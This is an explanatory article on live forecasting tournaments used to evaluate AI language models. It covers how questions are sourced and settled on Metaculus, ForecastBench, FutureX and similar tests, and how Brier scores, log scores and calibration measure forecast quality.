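# Live forecasting tournaments as tests of AI judgment

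## What a live forecasting test is and why it is used on AI

A live forecasting test asks people or AI systems to estimate the probabilities of future events, records their answers, and scores them once the outcomes are known. If the participants compete for a ranking, the test is a tournament. Typical questions concern elections, company filings, fuel prices or the fate of a bill in a legislature, and many are settled within weeks or months. Psychologists, and later the US intelligence agencies, used the format to measure how well people predict events. Since 2024 researchers have also run such tests continuously on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text that may well contain the answers to any older exam, so researchers ask them about events whose outcomes cannot be in that text because they have not happened yet.

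The usual competitor in a tournament is a bot, which is a language model with a program around it called a scaffold. The blogger Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, writes that the scaffold takes the model through a long research process, supplying prompts, tools and advice on when to hand part of the work to another agent.

### One question from start to finish

Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has run tournaments for bots since 2024. In its Spring 2026 season, which ran from January to mid-April, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). One question was "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" Anthropic makes Claude, and the US government uses the designation to mark a supplier as a security threat.

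A question with a title like that also has rules, written in advance, for deciding its outcome. Platforms call this decision "resolution", though "settlement" is the plainer word. The rules have to cover cases that a one-line title leaves unclear. For example, a court may suspend a designation without striking it down, or one department may apply the label while others keep buying, and a forecaster needs to know which of these would count as Yes. Organizers can also annul a question, as Metaculus did with 30 of that season's 327.

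Metaculus released one question every two hours, around the clock, and closed each after 90 minutes. The rules in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allow no human in the loop and require every bot to post a comment explaining its reasoning beside its forecast. Metaculus also enters its own bots, which share one prompt of about 30 lines and differ mainly in the model behind them. Each bot runs a news search and places a summary of the results under the question's background and settlement rules. The prompt describes the model as a professional forecaster in a job interview and lists four things to write before the number: the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. It also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. The model does this five times, and the bot submits a combination of the five answers. On the Anthropic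 question, this procedure would push the model to establish whether the label was in force that day, and then to consider what might change by 1 May.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate bot, which they ran about 30 times on each of 15 questions from the same tournament, including whether Frontier Airlines' parent company would file for bankruptcy protection before May. Each run begins with six web searches, three for existing forecasts and three for causal factors. The model then writes an outside-view estimate based on how often such things happen in general, an inside-view estimate based on the particulars of the case, and a contrarian estimate. The bot averages the three as log-odds, converting each probability p into the logarithm of p/(1−p), taking the mean and converting back. Estimates of 5%, 10% and 40% would combine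 to about 14%, compared with 18% for a plain average. The model then criticizes the result in another call and sets the final number in a last one.

When the researchers compared twelve runs of the model on the same question, they typically found about five factual points on which the runs contradicted each other. A bot's published probability is therefore one of a range of answers it might have given, which is a reason to run the model several times and combine the results.

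The designation was in force on 1 May, and Metaculus settled the Anthropic question as Yes. A bot that had answered 70% would have a Brier score of 0.09. This score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus ranks its bots by a different measure, the peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. Against a single rival at 50%, the bot would gain about 34 points, and it would have lost about 51 had the answer been No. Neither score shows whether 70% was a good answer. Events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten, so a forecaster's skill can be judged only over many questions.

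### Why fixed benchmarks wear out

A conventional benchmark is a fixed list of problems with known answers, and it becomes less useful the more it is used. Copies of the problems and answers spread across the web, developers collect web text to train the next model, and that model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. A model that has memorized the answers to 40% of a set of yes-or-no questions and guesses at random on the rest will get about 70% right. A model that has memorized nothing but has some skill may also get 70% right, and nobody can tell the two apart from the score alone.

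Forecasting researchers first tried backtests, which ask a model about past events whose outcomes it supposedly does not know. For a backtest to be valid, those outcomes must come after the model's training cutoff, the date after which it is said to have seen no training data. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated in 2023. That is a fair question for a model whose training data stopped before the end of that year, but it is worthless for successors trained on later data that may reveal the answer.

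Backtest questions go out of date quickly because newer models have later training cutoffs. Danny Halawi and colleagues assembled a set from questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, and it was already too old for the newest models when Karger and colleagues wrote later in 2024. The cutoff is also only an estimate, usually based on the dates of the text in the main phase of training, and later phases can add newer facts without anyone recording it. Developers have a financial interest in their scores too, and outsiders can spot crude manipulation more easily than quiet tuning to a known test.

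Leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster before it answers. Contamination is leakage through training data. A live test prevents contamination, provided that the organizers record the forecast before the outcome exists, because the model cannot have memorized the answer. The model may still have memorized useful facts, such as how often American airlines have gone bankrupt, but drawing on that kind of knowledge is part of the skill.

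In a live test, a bot with web access can still copy a crowd forecast (the combined forecast of many people, such as a median or the price on a prediction market) and submit it as its own. Metaculus hid its human professionals' forecasts from the bots for this reason. Live tests can also take years to score. On ForecastBench, the forecast horizon (the time between a forecast and the settlement of its question) ranges from seven days to ten years, so nobody can score the longest forecasts from its first round until 2034.

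### From expert judgment to superforecasters

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, began this line of work in the 1980s. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about fundamental matters, and wondered what "expert" could mean if they did. He collected checkable political and economic predictions from a growing range of specialists, 284 in all, and waited to see whether they came true. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported that the specialists had done barely better than chance.

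In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, opened a four-year tournament in which university teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. It outperformed the other teams by so much that IARPA dropped them after two years. Tetlock called the project's best volunteers, roughly the top 2% each year, superforecasters. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back toward the average the following season, but on the whole they did not. Tetlock described their habits in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner. Metaculus pays a comparable group, its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their strong records on the platform and clear explanations of their reasoning.

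Harford sees the same motive behind the tests now given to AI. Experts and language models are both good at producing plausible justifications, so readers can learn little about what either knows from how persuasive a justification is. Scoring their predictions gives readers a record that is harder to explain away.

### Language models enter the tournaments

Research on AI forecasting started with backtests. Autocast, a dataset that Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2022, paired past forecasting-tournament questions with an archive of dated news articles, so that researchers could show a model only what had been published at the time. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on a later forecasting benchmark, Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a live tournament in 2023 and found that it did not significantly beat assigning 50% to every question. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues reported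 that a system combining news search with structured reasoning came close to the human crowd's accuracy in a backtest. The same year, Schoenegger and colleagues reported that the combined forecast of twelve language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people over a three-month tournament. Karger and colleagues objected that this study had too few questions to support much of a conclusion. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus distrusts later claims of parity with superforecasters because they rest on backtests.

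Two ongoing live tests began in 2024. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, at first gave language models a new set of 1,000 questions every two weeks. Its market questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Its dataset questions are templates filled with data series, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the month's figure. The Metaculus bot tournaments started in the third quarter of 2024 and, unlike ForecastBench in its first form, gave bots and professional forecasters the same questions each season. Human experts led clearly in the early rounds of both tests. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that by late 2026 the professionals' lead on Metaculus was too small to distinguish from chance.

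### What a score might measure

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), an overview of the platform's AI tests, presents forecasting as a test of information retrieval, world modeling and judgment under uncertainty. It helps to divide these skills a little differently, into finding information, turning it into a probability, and judging what to do. Interpreting any result in this field depends on how well a forecasting score measures each of the three.

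Another question from the Spring 2026 season asked whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would file the registration statement for a stock market listing before 15 March. On 30 January Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, reported that the company was aiming to list in the fourth quarter and had begun informal talks with banks. A bot whose search missed that report lacked important evidence. A bot that found it still had to work out how likely a fourth-quarter target made a filing in the next six weeks, given that companies usually file some months before listing and that informal talks are an early stage. American companies can also submit a first draft confidentially, so the bot had to check whether such a draft would count under the settlement rules.

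Experimenters can separate the effect of finding information from the effect of making estimates with it by holding one of them constant. Metaculus gave eleven bots the same model but different search arrangements, and the scores were too close to identify the best arrangement. Reber and colleagues instead compared different models using the same information, on 59 games of an American college basketball tournament. They gathered three scouting reports on each team beforehand and let every run use only those reports, so that differences in search could not explain differences between the models.

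Deciding what to do is further removed from what the tournament tests. According to Nolan, OpenAI hoped to go public before Anthropic. If Anthropic's directors had been wondering whether to list sooner, a low probability of an OpenAI filing by mid-March would have helped them somewhat. They would also have needed to know how investors would receive two such companies at once, what a delay would cost, and how OpenAI would respond to their own move. Forecasters were not scored on any of these. Several are conditional questions, which ask what would happen if the company took a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions among the unsolved problems, but argues that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary ones.

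People who use a forecast to make a decision also want to know which facts it depends on, so they can check them before acting. Reber and colleagues asked models to name, in advance, the factual points on which repeated forecasts of the same event would disagree. The models' lists matched the actual disagreements less often than a random reshuffling of the same items would have. Missing information may partly explain this result for the Metaculus questions, where the model making the list saw only the question, not the search results. For the basketball games, the model had read every scouting report used in the forecasts, and it still did worse than random reshuffling.

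## Where the questions come from and how they are settled

Organizers of a live test cannot reuse a question once its outcome is public, so they need a steady supply of new ones whose outcomes are still uncertain but can be checked later. They fill in templates from data series or fixture lists, take questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, write them by hand, or have language models write them. Larger tests tend to combine several of these methods.

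### Templates and timetables

ForecastBench's dataset questions come from five sources: ACLED, a database of protests and political violence; FRED and DBnomics, which hold economic statistics; Yahoo Finance; and Wikipedia. A program fills in the country, the current figure and the date in a fixed sentence, such as the one about protests in Niger. In the original 2024 design, Karger and colleagues asked for eight probabilities on each dataset question, one for each forecast horizon.

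Half of each 1,000-question set was made by joining questions in pairs. Forecasters had to give a probability for each of the four ways a pair could come out, which tests whether they notice when events are related. A record high for American shares and an American recession are strongly related, while a record high and a Spanish victory in the next World Cup are probably not. Pairing is also an easy way to get more questions. The bank held 6,435 single questions at the time and more than six million pairs.

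Every night ForecastBench's program adds questions, updates the figures and removes questions that are invalid or already have outcomes. A small language model sorts the rest by subject and discards poor ones. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes its results, described the same nightly intake in 2026.

Metaculus uses a similar method for MiniBench, a series of two-week tournaments with about 60 questions each. In *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, its announcement of the Spring 2026 season, Metaculus said that a program writes and settles the questions from public data such as FRED series, Google search trends and share prices, and that model-written questions would follow later. Bot makers get their scores within weeks instead of months, but Metaculus acknowledges on the *MiniBench* page that this comes with some loss of question quality.

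FutureX, which researchers at ByteDance (TikTok's parent company) and several universities started in 2025, has a wider range of templates. According to *FutureX* (2025), the paper that introduced it, an AI agent first collected 2,008 websites. Language models cut these to 636 by removing duplicates and sites that were unsuitable or rarely updated, and human reviewers kept 195. For each site without ready-made questions, a model proposed templates, a program checked that it could retrieve the answer from the page, and a person chose the best ones. In one template, the question is which car will hold a given rank in a given list on a Chinese car-review site. FutureX varies the rank, list and date so that developers cannot train a bot on the same question every day. The 61 daily and 71 weekly templates produced 498 questions a week.

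Unlike the other tests, FutureX asks for a single answer instead of a probability. A bot that is 51% sure of Yes and one that is 99% sure submit the same answer, so the test cannot measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) lists the four levels of question in use by March 2026 and their weights in the overall score. Choices from a short list count for 10% and searches with several correct answers for 20%. Open-ended questions about quantities that change little count for 30%, and those about volatile quantities for 40%.

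The questions in *Futurex Online* for 19–25 August 2026 are mostly about scheduled announcements and sports fixtures, such as Walmart's exact quarterly revenue, the number of runs in a baseball game, and how often the word "tariff" would appear in the minutes of the US central bank. The stated deadline for submissions was midnight at the end of 19 August, Beijing time. At least a dozen of the questions were due to have answers earlier that day, including Britain's July inflation rate. If the organizers enforced the deadline as written, a bot that submitted in the evening could have looked up those answers.

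Questions based on a sports calendar need even less writing. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) registered all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup and added 15 questions about the tournament as a whole, such as who would win it. Each match entry listed the teams, the stage, the kickoff time and the settlement rule. A scheduler requested forecasts from seven language models when the stage opened, 24 hours before kickoff and two hours before kickoff. It stored the planned and actual time of each request, so anyone can check that a forecast preceded the match. Schröder and colleagues gave the models no form tables, injury lists or betting odds, which makes the test easy to extend to other competitions. They were preparing to add the English and German leagues.

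### Markets and the filters they need

Traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. These sites offer thousands of ready-made questions with settlement rules attached. Many are useless for a test because some have nearly certain outcomes, others are vague, and dozens may depend on the same football match. Karger and colleagues favored questions with a lot of trading, which tend to be better.

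Tao, Li and Fan (2026) used stricter filters in *ForecastGym*. They took yes-or-no questions closing within 14 days, so that outcomes would arrive soon, but dropped those closing within 48 hours, to leave time for revising forecasts. They also dropped questions priced below 10% or above 90%. When the market price is 97%, almost any sensible forecaster will answer in the nineties, so scores will hardly differ. A language model then removed questions with vague rules or hard-to-verify outcomes.

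Of 6,754 candidates, 279 were eligible. Tao and colleagues selected 150 of these, with quotas for subject and trading activity and at most one question per real-world event. A single match can have separate markets for the winner, the margin and the total score, but a forecaster who misjudges one team may get all three wrong, so three questions would give little more evidence than one.

The batch opened on 14 September 2026. The filters seem to have worked, since the opening market prices had an average Brier score of 0.215 on the 144 questions that Tao and colleagues could score, not far below the 0.25 for always answering 50%, and 46.5% of the questions resolved Yes. But the price filter also excludes unlikely events, so the batch can't test whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, which is often what people want to know about wars and epidemics.

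FutureX used a different standard for deciding when a market question is too easy. In one week of July 2025, it collected 487 questions from prediction markets and used language models to remove 294 as harmful or subjective, including one that asked whether "we" would win 100,000 at a hackathon the next day. It then cut the remaining 193 to 36 by discarding most yes-or-no questions, on the grounds that random guessing gets half of them right. That objection is sound when bots submit bare answers but much weaker when they submit probabilities, because a guesser who says 50% every time earns a poor score. The August 2026 release of FutureX included yes-or-no questions again, mostly at the easiest level.

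### Questions written by people

People have written most of the questions in Metaculus' main bot tournament. The platform runs three seasons a year, each with 300 to 500 questions. For Spring 2026, it planned to import most of the questions from its regular feed so that it could compare the bots with the human crowd there. For the summer, it announced a mix of imported and custom-written questions.

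Of the 327 questions that Metaculus asked in the spring, 56% were binary (yes or no), 31% numeric and 13% multiple choice. One numeric question asked for the average American price of regular gasoline in April, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon. A multiple-choice question asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, and the answer was second or third.

Among the binary questions, 67% resolved No, close to the share of roughly 70% on the main Metaculus site. People tend to ask whether something notable will happen by a deadline, and usually it does not. A bot can use this pattern to score better without knowing anything about the events. Answering 33% to every binary question would have given it a Brier score of about 0.22, instead of the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The prompt for Metaculus' own bots includes a reminder that the world mostly changes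 slowly, which also pushes their forecasts toward No.

Numeric questions, which forecasters answer with a curve of probabilities over the possible values, can go wrong in a less obvious way. Metaculus set up one question, on how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, as if fractions of an aircraft were possible. Some bot makers noticed that they could raise their scores without improving the forecast by putting all their probability on whole numbers. Human forecasters have to draw their curves by clicking on a screen and could not easily do the same. When Metaculus finds such questions, it converts them to a format with separate outcomes.

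### Questions written by language models

A language model that writes forecasting questions tends to repeat itself and get current facts wrong. For example, it may produce a question about whether a space mission will launch this year when the agency has already postponed it to next year. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent both problems by giving the model a source text to start from and letting it search the web. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems.

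One project started with 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. An AI agent drafted one to seven rough questions from each text, and another agent added precise settlement rules, producing 14,073 questions. Other agents then rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an automated system could settle it. Only questions with the top rating on all three were kept. Removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine of the questions generated.

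Outside experts judged about three quarters of a sample of 149 questions acceptable. They called another 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed, although the filters were meant to remove both kinds. In a second check, Bosse and colleagues had several models forecast on the full set, assuming that better forecasters should score better on good questions. As expected, Gemini 3 Pro did best, with a Brier score of 0.134, followed by GPT-5 at 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.179.

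Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that newspapers mostly report what happened and seldom mention what did not. Questions written from the news after the event will therefore have the answer Yes too often, and many will be ones that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions in advance, and only 29% came out Yes, about the same share as on Metaculus.

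### What the questions are about

Each source covers some subjects more than others. Paleka and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms concentrate on topics that competitive forecasters enjoy, and they see little evidence that success on these questions carries over to other topics. Automated sources are even more lopsided. In Karger and colleagues' original count, ACLED supplied 3,220 of ForecastBench's 6,435 questions, because one template about protests or violence produces a question for every country in the database.

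That count describes the question bank from which Karger and colleagues sampled the test. They drew an equal number of questions from each of the nine sources so that no single source would dominate, then spread them across subjects. Each question from the five data sources called for forecasts at eight horizons, while each market question called for only one forecast. If every source had filled its quota, the data sources would have supplied 56% of the single questions but 91% of the forecasts on them. AI systems do not do equally well on the two kinds of question, so any overall average depends on how the organizers weight them.

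Sport made up 95.5% of the Polymarket candidate questions that Tao and colleagues screened and 92.2% of those from Kalshi. Although they set quotas for six subject areas, including politics, economics and science, 109 of their final 150 questions were on sports and culture. Bosse and colleagues' questions reflect the news of autumn 2025. More than a third concern regulation or American government policy, 8% the diplomacy around the war in Gaza, and 4% the inspection of Iran's nuclear program. Metaculus' human-written questions cover the widest range of subjects, from elections and pandemics to space and computing.

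All these methods are limited to questions whose answers somebody will publish by a known date, so the tests are full of questions about official statistics, company results and votes. Questions such as whether a minister privately regrets a decision, or whether a new policy caused a fall in crime, may matter more, but no organizer can settle them by looking up the answer.

### Annulments, disputes and errors

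Questions are easiest to settle when one official source gives the answer. LLM-SoccerArena counts the result after 90 minutes plus stoppage time, excluding extra time. Schröder and colleagues ask separately which team will advance in a knockout match, because a match that is a draw under this rule still sends one team through. For FutureX, a program visits the source website up to four times on the day the answer is due, and a language model extracts the answer from the page. The team drops sites that block automated visitors. When the model extracts a wrong answer or none, people review the case and rewrite the model's instructions.

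ForecastBench settles dataset questions using the latest available data, so an answer can change from Yes to No if a statistical agency revises an old figure. For market questions that are still open, it uses the previous day's crowd forecast as a provisional outcome, then replaces it with the final outcome when the platform settles the question.

Organizers annul a question when its rules do not give a clear answer or the source fails to publish one. Metaculus lost 9% of its Spring 2026 questions to annulment or other settlement problems. Among the tournament's questions for professional forecasters, one in 100 was lost, because of an ambiguity. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus' historical annulment rate at about 8% and estimate about 4% for their own questions. They take this as a sign that their automated system writes clearer rules. The evidence is thin, because the estimate rests on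 three questions in a sample of 100 and its 95% confidence interval, 1.1% to 8.4%, includes the Metaculus figure. One of the three failed only because a US government shutdown stopped data collection. In the other two, the source named in the rules did not publish the figure.

On prediction markets, the platform settles each question, and traders with money at stake may dispute the ruling. Tao and colleagues leave out questions with disputed or ambiguous settlements. In their first batch, a platform settled one canceled question at 50/50, so forecasts on it could be neither right nor wrong. Another question still had no platform ruling a week after the event, so they used the official result. Leaving out disputed questions makes the scores more reliable, but it also removes cases in which a forecaster would have gained by reading the rules closely. That skill matters in the tournaments. Several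 bot makers who answered Metaculus' survey after the spring season blamed their worst misses on settlement rules and unusual cases, and the winning bot takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide each question.

Automated settlement adds its own errors. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro look up each outcome, with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. The three copies gave differing answers on 131 of the 1,499 questions. An expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that two outcomes were reversed and two questions should have been annulled. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. The Gemini agents never annulled a question on their own, because they tended to rely on search-page snippets without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

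This kind of error hurts confident, correct forecasters most, because the score treats their forecasts as confident mistakes. Checking by hand would catch many of these errors, but the expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. At that rate, the full set would have taken about 325 hours.

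## Scoring one forecast: Brier score, log score and calibration

Once a question has an outcome, the organizers turn each forecast into a score. The most widely used score comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will score than to analyze the weather, so they may write down something other than what they believe. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so.

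### Scores that reward honest forecasts

The simplest scoring rule gives forecasters as many points as the probability they put on what happened, so that 80% on a correct Yes earns 0.8, but it rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* demonstrates this with a die. A forecaster who knows that a six comes up one time in six, and reports 17%, will average 0.72 points per roll. Reporting 5% raises the average to 0.80, and reporting zero raises it further.

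The Brier score does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1−p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = q(1−q) + (p−q)².

The term q(1−q) depends only on the event. The term (p−q)² penalizes reporting something other than the true belief, and it is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 90% adds 0.2², or 0.04, for a total of 0.25, which is no better than reporting 50%.

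Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. For yes-or-no questions it is zero or negative, and higher is better. If a forecaster believes the probability of "yes" is q and reports p, the expected log score is q ln p + (1−q) ln(1−p), which is highest when p equals q. With a true belief of 70%, the expected log score is −0.61 for an honest report, −0.69 for a report of 50% and −0.76 for a report of 90%. The 50% and 90% reports have the same expected Brier score, but the overconfident 90% report has a worse expected log score.

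Plain accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecaster put more than 50% on the right answer. It is proper only in the weak sense, because an honest report does no better than many dishonest ones. Someone who believes 70% has the same expected accuracy, 70%, whether they report 51%, 70% or 100%. Accuracy is also a poor measure of skill on rare events. If 5% of a set of questions resolve Yes, a bot that answers No to all of them is 95% accurate.

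### What a confident miss costs

The two strictly proper scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong.

| Forecast for Yes | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Log score if Yes | Log score if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 |

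If the answer is No, a bot that gave Yes a 99% chance has a Brier score about a fifth worse than one that gave it 90%, but a log score twice as bad. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question never exceeds 1, while a forecaster who gives 100% to something that doesn't happen gets a log score of minus infinity. Since Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, it accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Even within those limits, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The change improves a forecaster's average score only if they are wrong on fewer than about one in 250 such questions.

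The better choice of penalty depends on how people will use the forecasts. Under the Brier score, mistaking a 5% risk for a 1% risk adds 0.0016 to the penalty on average, the same as mistaking 50% for 54%. Under the log score, the first mistake adds 0.041 and the second only 0.003. Gneiting and Raftery give the general version of this comparison, in which each user acts once the probability passes a threshold that suits their own potential losses. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, while the log score gives far more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. An insurer or a public health agency that worries about unlikely disasters therefore has reason to prefer the log score.

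The heavy penalty also explains why many bot makers limit forecasts to a range, for instance 3% to 97%. A proper score rewards a bot for reporting its true belief, but a model's stated probability usually leaves out the chance that the model has misread the settlement rules, relied on old news or confused millions with billions. Suppose a bot forecasts 99.9% on 100 questions and is wrong on two of them. Its average log score is −0.14, and a cap at 97% would improve that to −0.10. The same cap would barely change its Brier score, from 0.0200 to 0.0197.

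After its Fall 2025 season, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Of the winners, 38% capped their forecasts. The share was 47% among the top 15 and 29% among the rest, a difference of about three bots. Capping also had a correlation of 0.48 with score among winners. But the survey covered many other practices, and people who cap may be more careful in other ways, so the arithmetic is a better reason to cap than the survey is.

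Wrong settlements give bot makers another reason to avoid extreme forecasts. If the organizers record the opposite of the true answer on one question in 20, an event with a true probability of 99% will be recorded as Yes only about 94% of the time. A forecaster who wants the best Brier or log score should report 94%, because both scores compare the forecast with the recorded outcome. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the best forecast is still 50%.

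Paleka and colleagues calculate the limits on a forecaster's probabilities that give the best expected log score when some outcomes are recorded wrongly. Their simple model assumes that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that every question has the same chance η of a reversed outcome. The best lower limit is 2η/(1+2η), and the best upper limit is one minus that figure. The limits are about 9% and 91% if 5% of outcomes are reversed, and about 4% and 96% if 2% are. At the 5% error rate, the average gain is only about 0.005 per question. Real errors tend to cluster on questions with unclear rules, so a bot that can recognize those questions would do better to hedge on them and stay confident elsewhere.

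### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can score badly because of poor calibration, where, for example, events given 80% happen only 60% of the time. A forecaster can also score badly because of poor discrimination, which means giving much the same probability to events that happen and events that don't. A single average doesn't distinguish these faults, but in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to measure them separately.

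The method is to group forecasts by their stated probability and compare each group with its outcomes. If b is the share of all questions that came out Yes, then

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty is b(1−b), the score of someone who gives every question the probability b. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its questions that came out Yes. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share of Yes answers and b. Both averages give larger groups more weight. The formula is exact when all the forecasts in a group are identical, and approximate when a group covers a range such as 60% to 70%. Murphy called miscalibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution", but "resolution" can also mean the settling of a question. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and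 discrimination* (2026) uses the plainer names and proves that a wide family of scores can be split in the same way.

If 30 of 100 questions come out Yes, a forecaster who says 30% every time has no miscalibration and no discrimination, and gets a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster gives 60% to 40 of the questions, of which 24 come out Yes, and 10% to the other 60, of which six come out Yes. Calibration is again perfect, but discrimination is 0.06, which improves the score to 0.15. If the second forecaster had said 80% instead of 60% on the 40 likelier questions, miscalibration would have added 0.016 to the score.

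Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of skill. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a conclave of 100 cardinals and a separate question for each on whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in 100 is elected, but provides no information about which one. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster looks worse on calibration, because one of the five events given 10% happened, a rate of 20%, and none of the events given 0.5% did.

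Both proper scores correctly rank the informed forecaster first. Its Brier score is 0.0085 against 0.0099, because a gain of 0.0019 in discrimination outweighs 0.0005 of miscalibration. The log score separates the two more clearly, at −0.032 per question against −0.056. The informed forecaster's miscalibration in this example depends on there being only one conclave. Over many conclaves, cardinals given 10% might well win 10% of the time, and the informed forecaster would then be calibrated too, while the forecaster who always says 1% would remain just as uninformative.

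In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) applied Murphy's formula to a backtest of Claude Opus on settled Polymarket questions. They gave the model only the text of each question and no search results. On about 1,500 questions settled after June 2025, uncertainty was 0.215, miscalibration 0.012 and discrimination 0.034, for a Brier score of 0.193. The model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but they did not distinguish very well between events that happened and events that didn't. Perfect discrimination would have been 0.215. No forecaster could have reached that, because some of the events were unpredictable, but a bot with access to current news should get closer.

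Miscalibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. Bot makers can compare a bot's past forecasts with the outcomes, fit a curve, and use it to adjust new forecasts, for example by turning every 90% into 84%. When Metaculus tested such a correction on bots from two of its seasons, the average Brier score on binary questions improved by 0.016. In Li and colleagues' test, even a perfect correction would have improved Opus's score by only 0.012. The correction changes every 90% forecast in the same way and can't separate the mistaken ones from the rest, so better discrimination has to come from better information or better reasoning.

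### Why averages depend on the questions

The best achievable Brier score depends on how predictable the events are. A forecaster who knows only that an event has a 50% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.25 at best. If the chance is 5%, the best expected score is 0.0475. When a test averages scores across such questions, those with probabilities near 50% dominate the result.

Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions about rare events and 50 coin-flip questions. One forecaster knows exactly which rare events will happen, and so scores 0 on those questions instead of 0.0475, but has no special knowledge of the coin-flip questions and scores 0.25 on them. The average is 0.125. Another forecaster has no special knowledge of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin-flip questions, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks well ahead on the Brier score,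 although perfect foresight about rare events would be astonishing and very valuable to anyone preparing for disasters. The log score puts the two almost level, at about −0.35 and −0.34, assuming that the second forecaster got the 0.15 with calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%.

Comparisons between different sets of questions can mislead even more. In Li and colleagues' set, Opus had a Brier score of 0.207 on questions settled before 2025 and a better score, 0.193, on those settled after June 2025. Its discrimination fell from 0.048 to 0.034, so the better score does not show that the model was better at forecasting events it had not read about. The share of Yes answers was further from 50% in the later set, which lowered uncertainty by 0.018, more than the whole improvement in the score. Better calibration made up for most of the lost discrimination.

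Li and colleagues therefore compare each model with a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that came out Yes. On the later questions, this forecast scored 0.216. Qwen2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, scored 0.234, which is better than answering 50% every time but worse than the constant forecast. Four Claude models without search scored between 0.183 and 0.192, so reading the questions improved on the constant forecast by only 0.024 to 0.033.

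The constant forecast has an unfair advantage because it uses the share of Yes answers, which nobody knows until the questions are settled. In 1950, Brier made the same point about rain forecasts. In his example, it rained on three days out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every day would have scored 0.42, while one who relied on a historical average of 20% would have scored 0.44. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores are twice those used for yes-or-no questions today.) In a live test, beating the constant forecast by a small margin is therefore slightly more impressive than it looks.

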